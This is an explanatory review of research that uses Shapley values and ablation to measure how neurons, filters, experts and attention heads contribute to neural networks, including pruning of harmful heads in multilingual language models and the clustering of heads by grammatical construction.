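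D can show that many neurons contribute, but not whether they can replace one another. The three-head example and the network of independent heads with the same Shapley values both have a D of 0.90, even though the first network survives the loss of A and the second loses more than a third of its score.

*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to foraging networks of up to 100 elements, where testing every combination is impossible.

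### A harmful input and the loop that cancels it

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) traced a strong pair interaction to its cause. They evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play Space Invaders. Twelve of the neurons receive a compressed version of the screen, and six represent the possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

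The researchers first removed neurons and connections one at a time, with 8,192 games for each removal. Cutting a connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. But switching off neuron 0 entirely, which cuts this loop and the neuron's ten other connections, did almost no harm.

Next, Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The loop had a high positive value. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made little difference. They then scored all 1,275 pairs of connections and found the strongest synergy between the loop and this connection.

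This happens because the input from neuron −4 excites neuron 0, which represents the action of doing nothing, while the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive, so the agent does nothing too often and its score falls sharply. If the input is also missing, neuron 0 is no longer overactive, and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in which a second brain lesion reversed a deficit caused by the first.

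A simplified version, in which the agent scores 10 unless it freezes and 0 if it does, shows how the different measures treat the two connections:

| Connections on | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 10 |
| loop only | 10 |
| input only | 0 |
| both | 10 |

The loop has a leave-one-out effect of 10 and a Shapley value of 5. The input has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of −5, so the Shapley value reveals interference that the single lesion misses. The pair's interaction index is 10 − 10 − 0 + 10, or +10, which counts as synergy. But the network does just as well with neither connection as with both, so a positive index can arise just because one unit cancels the harm done by another. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have deleted the harmful input but instead added a loop to suppress it.

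This mechanism explains the values of the connections better than those of the neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all the neurons, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to the loop. But switching off the neuron removes both the loop and the harmful input, which does no harm in the simplified version. So the neuron's high value probably has another source as well.

They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed them most also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the leave-one-out ranking. But the correlation changes had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The correlation changes and the leave-one-out ranking both came from removing one part at a time, so both could miss the same interactions.

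The pair scores are less precise than the single values because Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated them from 100 random orders instead of 1,000. They looked for Sprague effects only among pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cutoff is arbitrary and directly affects how many they found. The loop and the input are the most convincing case because the wiring and the recorded activity support the score.

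### Critical filters in image networks

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to networks hundreds of times larger. They mainly studied Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With accuracy as the value function, they estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters, then removed the filters with the highest values. They measured the effect using 25,000 photographs that they had not used for the estimates.

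| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| top 10 | 38% |
| top 20 | 8% |
| top 30 | about chance |
| 20 at random | unchanged |

The top 30 are only 0.17 per cent of the filters, so the network depends heavily on very few of them. The comparison with random filters is a weak test, since 20 random filters have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of including any of the top 30. But it shows that most filters are individually dispensable.

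The other filters are still important collectively. Inception-v3 also fails after losing about a tenth of its filters at random, or about 1,720 filters, of which only about three would be among the top 30. If losing all 30 lowers accuracy by about 74 points, losing three might lower it by about 7, so most of the collapse probably comes from losing filters with values close to zero. Each of these filters may make a tiny contribution, or groups of them may compensate for one another until too many are gone. The individual Shapley values are consistent with either explanation.

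The most valuable filters tended to be in the early layers, which detect general patterns that later layers build on. Some of these early filters respond to white rather than black, or to vertical stripes rather than smooth surfaces. High-value filters in later layers respond to more complex properties, such as how crowded or colourful an image is.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for a single class. Their value function was recall, the share of photographs of that class that the network recognises. They first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, about 3,440 filters. In each of the four classes they present (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing the top 40 remaining filters sharply reduced recall but left overall accuracy intact. The intact accuracy is less surprising because the most generally useful filters were not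 removed.

Some of the class-specific filters are easy to interpret. One of the critical filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responds to their shape. Another critical filter for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Here, the Shapley value exposed a shortcut, since the network was using the person as evidence of a dumbbell.

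### Removing filters to repair a network

A negative Shapley value indicates that a filter interferes with the network, so removing such filters might improve the network without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet gender classifier they had trained on celebrity photographs. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate on similar photographs, but only 54.7 per cent accurate on Black women in PPB, a set of faces designed to represent women and men with different skin colours equally.

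They estimated the filters' values from accuracy on half of the PPB photographs, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the model on the other half. The removal raised accuracy for Black women to 81.9 per cent and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

The averages suggest that this repair made the network less accurate for men. Accuracy for Black women rose by 27.2 points. If they make up a quarter of the photographs, as Ghorbani and Zou's description of PPB implies, this alone would raise the average by 6.8 points, the whole reported increase. Accuracy for white women also rose substantially, so accuracy for men must have fallen by enough to offset that gain. This would be expected if the repair made the network more likely to answer "female" for any face. Removing filters can push such a network towards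 one answer. When Ghorbani and Zou removed large numbers of low-value filters from SqueezeNet, accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell abruptly from 60 to 40 per cent, the shares of the two genders in that collection. The repaired network is fairer by the measure they chose, but the overall scores do not show whether it became better at recognising Black women's faces or just answers "female" more often.

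The other repair concerned adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The attacker took 30 small steps to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and could change each pixel's brightness by at most 16 of 255 levels. The value function was the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Because Shapley values are additive, each filter's score is its value to the attacker minus its value for ordinary classification. Filters with high scores therefore tend to help the attacker but contribute little to ordinary classification.

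Removing the 16 filters with the highest scores reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is about how often a random guess among the 1,000 classes would match the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent.

Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the repair is not an effective defence against a white-box attacker, who can inspect the modified network and design new attacks for it. The near-perfect result applies only to attacks designed for the original network. Attacks designed for other networks succeeded 37 per cent less often on average after the repair. These attacks were not used to choose the filters, so this result is better evidence that the repair made the network more robust, though the improvement is far smaller.

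### Comparison with neuron conductance

At the time, the leading method for scoring neurons was neuron conductance. It extends integrated gradients, a technique that changes the input step by step from a blank baseline to the real image and uses derivatives to attribute the resulting change in the output. Conductance measures how much of that change passes through a given neuron. Ghorbani and Zou compared it with Shapley values in four experiments:

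| Test | Shapley values | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Recall for carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Recall for carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on PPB after the repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the original attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping the attack | 67% | 53.2% |

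The repair based on conductance removed 105 filters from SqueezeNet, many more than the one based on Shapley values.

Shapley values did better on every test, but the tests favour them. Each test removes filters and measures the effect on a score, and the Shapley calculation uses the same kind of removal and score. Conductance instead measures how signals flow through an intact network. For the general ranking of filters, conductance also used only 100 images, while the Shapley estimates used 25,000. The carousel comparison is more even because both methods used 25 images, but it is coarse, since recall on 25 test images can change only in steps of 4 points. The difference is still large, since removing ten filters left 5 correct answers with the Shapley ranking and 16 with the conductance ranking.

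These results make a good case for using Shapley values to choose which filters to remove, but they are weaker evidence that the values explain how the network works.

### Does the method account for interactions?

Ghorbani and Zou's formula accounts for interactions between neurons, as they say, but they report only one average for each filter and no score for any pair.

They illustrate the claim with two neurons for which performance is good when both are present or both are absent, and poor when only one is present. Suppose the score is 10 when both or neither are present, and 0 when only one is. Adding either neuron to an empty network lowers the score by 10, and adding it when the other is present raises the score by 10. Each neuron's Shapley value averages these two effects, so it is zero, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, even though the pair's interaction index is 10 − 0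 − 0 + 10, or +20.

The fragility of Inception-v3 limits the method in another way. A filter's estimate depends almost entirely on the orders in which it is among the first tenth removed, when on average only 5 per cent of the others are already off. If the filter has a perfect backup, the backup will still be running in about 19 of 20 such orders, and removing the filter will then make no difference. The filter's value will therefore be about a twentieth of that of an equally useful filter without a backup. The fraction would be a half in a network that kept working however many filters were missing. So for Inception-v3, the Shapley value is closer to a leave-one-out effect than the formula suggests, and it could still give filters with backups very low scores.

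In Ghorbani and Zou's class-specific experiments, removing filters with high Shapley values reduced recall more than removing those with large leave-one-out effects. Interactions may explain the difference, but so may the precision of the measurements. Recall on the 25 images used for scoring can change only in steps of 4 percentage points, so many filters probably had a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. The Shapley estimates average over many damaged networks, so they can rank filters whose leave-one-out scores are tied.

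The 30 filters whose joint removal makes Inception-v3 fail form only 435 pairs, compared with about 148 million pairs in the whole network. Interaction scores for those 435 pairs could show whether the filters have separate functions, whether they depend on one another, or whether some only cancel harm done by others, as in the loop in the Space Invaders network.

### The effect of dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, giving each filter a 50 per cent chance of being switched off. Its accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 95 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the original.

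The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero in the dropout network, which means that fewer filters had a large effect in either direction. The difference in the total performance shared among the filters is too small to explain this. Because the estimates stop at 60 per cent accuracy, the values sum to roughly 35 points with dropout and 38 without it, an average of about 0.012 and 0.013 points per filter.

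The dropout network was also more robust. It withstood the removal of almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-valued, and lost accuracy more slowly when Ghorbani and Zou removed the most valuable ones. But removing the top 30 filters, about 1 per cent of the total, could still destroy its performance. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that dropout encourages redundancy. The results fit that explanation, but independent filters with small, equal contributions could also produce a narrow spread of values, so negative pair scores would be more direct evidence.

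### From neurons to experts

Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, applied multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis to networks with very large outputs, such as images. Previous studies reduced a network's behaviour to one number, such as accuracy, but they calculated a unit's Shapley value separately for each pixel, token or logit in the output. For a network that generates images, this gives each unit a map of its contributions to every pixel, called a Shapley Mode. Each ablated run produces the entire output, so the same runs can be used for all its parts. The maps don't show which other units a unit's contributions depend on.

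They also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers and eight experts in each. An expert is a block of neurons, and a small component called a router selects two of the layer's eight experts for each token. Treating each expert as one player turns a model with billions of weights into a game with 256 players, fewer than a tenth of the number of filters in SqueezeNet. The game has 32,640 pairs, compared with about 148 million in Inception-v3, so scoring every pair would take far fewer measurements.

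## Which attention heads harm a multilingual model?

A multilingual language model uses one set of weights for every language, so a head that helps with one language may harm another. Held and Yang tested this in 2022 by removing, for each language, the heads of XLM-R Base that had negative Shapley values. Accuracy on one task rose in all 15 languages they tested. It is harder to establish whether the removed heads were harmful because they had specialised in other languages.

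### Transfer between languages

Cross-lingual transfer means training a model on a task in one language and then using it for the same task in another. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced XLM-R, the model that Held and Yang studied, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained it to fill in hidden words in text from 100 languages, without using translations. After fine-tuning (further training) on English examples of contradictions alone, for example, XLM-R can also detect contradictions in Swahili or Chinese, though less reliably.

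Adding languages helps this transfer at first and later harms it. Conneau and colleagues trained models of one size on between 7 and 100 languages. Accuracy rose between 7 and 15 languages, especially in languages with little training text, then fell in every language as more were added. The 7-language model scored 71.8 per cent and the 100-language model 67.7 per cent. They called this the "curse of multilinguality" and attributed it to limited capacity, since each new language reduces the others' share of a fixed number of weights. A wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model still scored lower.

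Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, found a similar loss with only two languages. On a test of finding names in text, models trained on one language scored 86.9 out of 100 on average, while models that had also learned English scored 84.7. Giving each language its own feedforward layers, which contain the neurons, reduced the competition and raised the score to 86.5. But these models lost most of the transfer between languages. After fine-tuning on English, they averaged only 13.8 on the other languages, compared with 57.4 for models that shared all their layers.

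Held and Yang doubted that a shortage of capacity was the only cause, because trained transformers have many weights they don't need. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in a translation model. The model lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. Held and Yang proposed that some heads specialise in the patterns of one language and add noise when the model processes others. If so, removing those heads should improve the model without new weights or further training.

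More recent work partly supports both sides. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS* and found that the penalty from adding languages shrinks as models get larger, as the capacity explanation predicts. But *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. It also finds that the loss seen in practice depends on the data, the computation and the evaluation method. Larger models help, but limited capacity may not be the underlying problem.

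### A measure with a sign

The usual score for attention heads at the time could not identify harmful ones. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head h by a number, ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They then used derivatives to measure how sensitive the model's error is to that number:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

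Here L(x) is the loss, or error, on example x. The derivative is negative if the head reduces the error and positive if the head increases it. The score averages the size of the derivative and ignores its sign. Michel and colleagues considered this crucial because a head's good and bad effects on different examples would otherwise cancel out.

Suppose head P has a derivative of −1 on each of ten examples, head Q has +1 on each, and head R has −1 on five and +1 on five. P always helps and Q always harms, yet all three score 1. Someone who prunes the lowest-scoring heads first will keep all three and remove heads that have little effect.

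Michel and colleagues had evidence that heads like Q exist. They removed each of 96 heads, one at a time, from an English-to-French translation model. Only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it.

Shapley values and leave-one-out effects both have a sign, so either can separate heads that help the model from heads that harm it. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of all 144 heads takes only 145 evaluations per language. Held and Yang note that any signed measure would work in their procedure, but they compared their pruning only with the gradient score and with random removal. Their results are therefore better evidence for using a signed measure than for using Shapley values in particular.

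### The effect of removing negative heads

Held and Yang used the Base version of XLM-R, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, using only English examples. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In part-of-speech tagging, it labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They tested inference in 15 languages and tagging in 13 of them.

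They estimated the Shapley values from 512 development examples per language, keeping at least half of the heads active. They removed a head only if its whole confidence interval was below zero, and they did not retrain the model. Each language therefore has its own list of 144 on-off settings for the same weights. They measured accuracy on separate test data, with about 5,000 sentence pairs per language for the inference task.

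For inference, they removed between four and nine heads per language. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 points, ranging from 0.4 in Swahili to 3.7 in Chinese, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. Their published accuracies give these averages for the three ways of choosing the same number of heads:

| Heads removed | Average change in inference accuracy |
|---|---|
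| Negative Shapley values | +1.59 |
| Lowest gradient scores | +0.44 |
| Random (average of ten selections) | −3.49 |

Removing heads at random lowered accuracy, so the gain does not come simply from having fewer heads. Held and Yang conclude that the gradient score mostly finds heads that have no effect, as one would expect from its formula. But in Chinese the gradient method raised accuracy to 77.2 per cent, the same as the Shapley values did, and the two methods also tied in Hindi. The gradient method's average is low partly because it lost 2.6 points in Greek.

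For tagging, Held and Yang found no negative heads in seven of the 13 languages, including English. In the other six, pruning raised accuracy:

| Language | Heads removed | No pruning | Shapley | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
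| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 62.6 | 48.9 | 55.3 |

The average gain in these six languages is 3.4 points, but without Chinese it is 1.6, about the same as the gain for inference. The 24.7 per cent gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase for Chinese, from 50.2 to 62.6.

Held and Yang removed heads one at a time, starting with the lowest Shapley values, and accuracy on inference stayed above that of the intact model for the first six removals. Averaged over all stages of pruning, the Shapley ranking beat random removal by 5.8 points but the gradient ranking by only 0.6. Its lead was largest with 44 per cent of the model's capacity remaining, at 20.9 points over random removal and 12.2 over the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking did better once more than 80 per cent of the heads were gone, but by then neither model was much better than guessing.

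This pattern makes sense because the gradient score describes heads in the intact model, whereas the Shapley estimates also include models missing nearly half their heads. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues that importance scores become outdated during pruning and recalculates them after each step. Held and Yang's ranking is fixed, but it averages over much of the range of model sizes where it performed best.

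### The head that helps only Swahili

The most specific evidence for Held and Yang's hypothesis comes from one head, the fifth in layer 6. Its value is positive for Swahili but strongly negative for the other 14 languages, and it is one of the two most harmful heads for each of those 14. The head rankings for most languages are closely correlated, but the Swahili ranking differs from all the others.

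Held and Yang examined which words this head connects. In one Swahili example, it linked the endings of two phrases that both mean "I live", one habitual and the other in the present tense. They also found that every token attended mainly to the separators, the special tokens that mark where a sentence starts or ends, in 56 per cent of Swahili inputs and an average of 41 per cent of inputs in the other languages. Earlier researchers had suggested that heads attend to separators when the pattern they have learned does not apply.

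By that measure, the head is inactive more often in Swahili than in the other languages. Held and Yang suggest that it captures a pattern that is infrequent in Swahili and mostly adds noise in other languages. The percentages could also mean that the head does less harm in Swahili because it is active less often, but this would explain a Shapley value near zero better than a positive one. Held and Yang acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention patterns are sound evidence of what a head does.

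The head's benefit to Swahili is probably small. Held and Yang pruned the Swahili model using the values for English, which removes this head and three others. Accuracy fell only from 63.4 to 63.3 per cent, or about five answers in 5,000, though removing the other three heads may have offset some of the loss from removing this one. Pruning with the values for Swahili gave 63.8 per cent, which is not significantly better than no pruning. Swahili has the least text in XLM-R's training data of the languages they tested, and they say it is unclear whether Swahili is an outlier because of its grammar or because of how the model learns from scarce data.

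Held and Yang also looked for heads that are useful in every language, but only two ranked in the top 20 for all 15. One of them, the eighth in layer 4, links words in one sentence of a pair to near-synonyms in the other, which helps with inference in any language. The true overlap may be larger, because the program stops sampling clearly useful heads early, which makes their exact order less certain.

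### Specific to a language or harmful in general?

Held and Yang tested whether the best heads to remove differ between languages, such as Hindi and English. They removed the four heads with negative Shapley values for English from the model in every language.

| Language | No pruning | Pruned with its own values | Pruned with English values |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| German | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
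| Chinese | 73.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Urdu | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Swahili | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

The average gain is 1.59 points whether or not heads are chosen separately for each language. Choosing them separately helped in five languages, harmed German and Urdu, and made no difference in the other eight. English improved by 1.0 point, even though the model was fine-tuned on English. Many of the heads Held and Yang removed therefore appear to be harmful across languages on the inference task.

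The eight ties, which include English itself, are surprisingly exact. In six of them, the two lists of heads have different lengths. For example, seven heads are negative for Hindi and only four for English, yet both lists give the same accuracy to a tenth of a point. The additional heads may make almost no difference, or one table may repeat some results from the other.

The English gain is consistent with the hypothesis, since a head that specialises in Swahili should also add noise in English. Held and Yang think the fifth head in layer 6 accounts for most of the success of the English values. Their accuracy tables do not include a test with only that head removed, which would show how much of the gain depends on it. They do not identify any language that benefits from the other three heads on the English list. There could be one among the 85 languages that XLM-R learned but they did not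 test. Until someone finds it, it is simpler to suppose these heads are not useful for inference.

Harmful heads also occur in models that do not serve many languages. Michel and colleagues found four in a model that only translates English into French, and Held and Yang mention earlier work in which pruning sometimes improved BERT, a similar model, without further training. A useful control would be to fine-tune an English-only model on the same inference data and prune it in the same way. If its accuracy also rose by about a point, interference from other languages would not be needed to explain the multilingual model's gain in English.

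The correlation between languages is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the inference examples are translations of the same sentences. Held and Yang chose them so that differences in content would not distort the comparison. But a head that harms the model's prediction on one example may therefore do so in several languages, even if the example is unrepresentative. The gains on separate test data do show that at least some of the harm extends beyond those 512 examples.

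The tagging results are better evidence for Held and Yang's hypothesis. Every head had a positive value for English, so pruning by the English values would have removed none. But removing a few heads improved accuracy in Arabic, Greek, French, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. These heads are useful in English and harmful in another language, as the hypothesis predicts. Vietnamese has no harmful heads even though its accuracy of 66.3 per cent is among the lowest, so low accuracy alone does not explain which languages have them.

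The largest tagging gain, in Chinese, is the hardest to interpret. Removing 18 random heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 55.3 per cent on average, about two fifths of the gain from removing the 18 with negative values. The average head therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.28 points when most of the others were running. Held and Yang describe random pruning as ineffective or harmful, but here it improved accuracy significantly. The English-trained tagger seems to have a broad problem with Chinese that weakening its attention partly relieves. Removing the heads with negative values instead of random ones adds another 7.3 points, so the Shapley values are informative, but a few specialised heads are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

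Held and Yang did not measure any pairs of heads. When they write that a head "introduces interference", they mean that its own average contribution is negative. Two invented pairs of harmful heads, D and E, show what this leaves out:

| Heads on | Score if D and E do the same harm | Score if they do separate harm |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 10 |
| D only | 9 | 9.5 |
| E only | 9 | 9.5 |
| both | 9 | 9 |

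In both cases each head has a Shapley value of −0.5, and removing both raises the score by 1. But removing only one has no effect in the first case and raises the score by 0.5 in the second. The pair's interaction index is 9 − 9 − 9 + 10, or +1, in the first case and zero in the second. The first index is positive because the harm overlaps, meaning that the two heads together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Since Shapley values are the same in both cases, Held and Yang's values do not show whether each of the four to nine heads they removed did separate harm.

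In most research on multilingual models, "interference" means the harm that one language does to another during training. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Interference Matrix*. They trained small models on each of 83 languages alone and on every possible pair, then calculated how much the second language increased the model's error on the first. Every pairing did some harm, except that Croatian slightly helped Bosnian. The harm was not symmetrical, and it depended more on whether two languages used the same script than on whether they belonged to the same family. Held and Yang instead measured what happens when a head is missing from a finished model. Interference during training and heads with negative values could each occur without the other.

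### Language-specific heads and neurons in other models

An earlier study, *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (Kim, Besacier and colleagues, 2021), found few signs of specialised heads in a model that translates five languages into English. The most important heads were the same for all five, and removing about 30 per cent of the model's heads had little effect on translation quality. In one of the rare exceptions, removing a head lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 points for other languages but raised it by 0.03 for Korean.

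Larger and more recent models do appear to contain language-specific heads. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) modified the gradient score to count only the examples on which a head reduces the error. In the earlier example, the helpful head P would score 1, the mixed head R 0.5 and the harmful head Q 0. The method is therefore suited to finding heads that a language needs, but it cannot distinguish a harmful head from an idle one.

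In each of three language models, the 2 per cent of heads with the highest scores for one language were switched off, excluding heads that were important in every language. For Chinese in Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 8.66 to 14.1. Switching off the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.94. In nearly every case, perplexity rose most for the language whose heads were off.

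This confirms that some heads specialise, but Held and Yang also hypothesise that specialised heads harm other languages. Liu and colleagues have one result that suggests this. Mistral-7B, a model trained mainly on English, often summarised articles in other languages in English, and only 35 per cent of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Switching off a small share of the heads with high English scores raised this to 100 per cent and raised the summaries' quality score from 50 to 80. The benefit came mainly from correcting the language. In Japanese, where 99 per cent of the summaries were already in the right language, the quality score hardly changed. English heads can clearly interfere with other languages, but here they do so by making the model write in English, which is different from adding noise to a judgement about two sentences.

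In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) ran a simpler test on Aya-23-8B, removing one head at a time and asking the model the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Removing some heads affected only one language, and removing certain heads corrected wrong answers. But the study covered only the last 12 layers, whereas Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads in the lower layers. Each question accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so small effects may be chance. Naufil notes that heads whose removal had no effect could be backups.

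In the closest parallel to Held and Yang's pruning experiment, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed information instead of heads. In *When Less Language is More*, they identified the directions in a model's internal representations that differ most between languages, subtracted those components in the middle layers, and restored them near the output. Average accuracy on school mathematics problems in 11 languages rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested. This supports the broader idea that language-specific signals can disrupt a task that does not need them.

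The results for English are ambiguous in the same way as Held and Yang's. English accuracy rose in seven of the ten models, fell in two and stayed the same in one. It rose by about 1.0 point on average, compared with 1.7 for all languages together. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the language-specific components from every layer made models more likely to answer in English, whatever the language of the question. The signals that disrupt reasoning in the middle of the network are therefore needed near the end to keep the answer in the question's language.

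Research on neurons suggests that language and task performance are often hard to separate. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on English and then changed the activity of neurons associated with the test language. This did not consistently improve inference or question answering. Setting Llama 3.1's Hindi neurons to zero lowered accuracy on Hindi inference only from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, but it lowered the share of Hindi questions with exactly correct answers from 38 to 23 per cent. With a different method of identifying Hindi neurons, the share stayed at 38 per cent. The two methods selected largely different neurons, so whether a neuron counts as language-specific depends partly on the method used to find it.

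Mondal and colleagues conclude that these neurons also take part in solving the task. Their experiment does not directly contradict Held and Yang, because it altered the neurons of the language being tested, not those of other languages. But it shows the risk of removing a unit because of its label. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for heads it associates with moving between languages. Switching off the 25 highest-scoring heads also harmed performance in English, which does not require moving between languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) finds that neurons that move information between language-specific and shared representations are essential for reasoning, although some are specific to one language.

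Another result fits Held and Yang's account better. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) examines how a model's first language affects its grammar in a second. It traces the influence to attention and finds less disruption when the model uses many of the same neurons with and without a prompt in the first language. This would be expected if, as Held and Yang hypothesize, interference comes from the parts of a network that languages do not share.

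## Do heads specialise in particular kinds of grammar?

Held and Yang used the Shapley values of heads to compare languages. The same method can compare grammatical constructions within one language. If a model relies on the same heads for two constructions, it may process them similarly. If the constructions that share heads also belong together in linguistic theory, the model may have learned something like the theory's categories. Fekete and Bjerva (2025) tested this in English in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They conclude that language models learn subnetworks, or sets of heads that handle related constructions. Their evidence is fairly strong for three groups of constructions and weak for the others.

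### From sentence pairs to head profiles

Fekete and Bjerva used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" is paired with "Many girls insulted herself", and "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" with "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 constructions, which Fekete and Bjerva list under 13 broader categories.

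They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two English models with 144 heads each. For each model, they trained a classifier to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. They shuffled the ungrammatical sentences within each construction so that the classifier could not just rely on the word that differed. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" might be paired with an unrelated sentence that wrongly uses "himself".

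Fekete and Bjerva trained the classifiers with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They chose adapters because they expected them to emphasise what the model had already learned instead of reshaping it. They trained each classifier on all 67 constructions at once, using 800 pairs from each. They used another 100 pairs per construction as development data and the last 100 to estimate Shapley values.

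They then used Held and Yang's method to calculate every head's value for accuracy on each of 67 constructions. This gives each construction a profile, a vector of 144 head values. The k-means algorithm sorted the profiles into ten clusters. It starts with ten centre points, assigns each profile to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its profiles, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

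Clustering depends on the sizes of the values as well as their signs, and the sizes are less precise because Held and Yang's method stops sampling a head once its sign is clear. The profiles are also coarse, because one pair out of 100 changes accuracy by a percentage point.

### The clusters

Six of the ten clusters correspond across the two models, and Fekete and Bjerva named each after the majority of its members. One is for negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. "The truck has ever tipped over" is wrong because it lacks such a context. Together, the two models' NPI clusters include all seven BLiMP constructions of this type and only one construction of another type.

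A head in BERT has no particular relation to the head at the same position in RoBERTa, so it makes sense to compare models by which constructions group together. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also avoids matching head positions between models, and compares languages by the heads involved in subject-verb agreement in each.

Some clusters mix categories in ways that make linguistic sense. RoBERTa has a cluster with all eight constructions for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch", not "this sketches"), three for agreement between subjects and verbs, and one from another category. Both kinds of agreement concern number. The filler-gap cluster, which is mainly about question words that have moved to the front of a clause, also includes sentences such as "It's himself that this cashier attacked", where another phrase has moved. These explanations are plausible, but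 they came after the clustering, and linguists could probably find a connection in many other groupings.

BERT's clusters are less tidy. One holds 25 of the 67 constructions. These come from nine categories and include all eight constructions for determiners and nouns. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa draws finer distinctions because its training data were ten times larger. It is also possible that k-means put these 25 together because none has a distinctive profile.

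The clusters also depend on where k-means happens to start. Fekete and Bjerva ran it 100 more times for each model and measured purity, the share of constructions that landed in the matching cluster of their reference grouping:

| Clusters compared | Purity | Constructions out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with BERT reference | 0.50 | 33 |
| RoBERTa with BERT reference | 0.53 | 36 |
| RoBERTa with RoBERTa reference | 0.77 | 51 |
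| Random with either reference | 0.28 | 19 |

All the real clusters did much better than random ones. But about half of BERT's constructions changed clusters when the same algorithm ran again on the same values. This is hard to reconcile with Fekete and Bjerva's remark that the runs "do not seem to differ significantly". BERT's reference grouping matched RoBERTa's clusters about as well as it matched BERT's own. The two models may therefore share some stable groups, and the rest of BERT's grouping may be largely arbitrary. The reruns do not show how much the profiles would change with different sentences.

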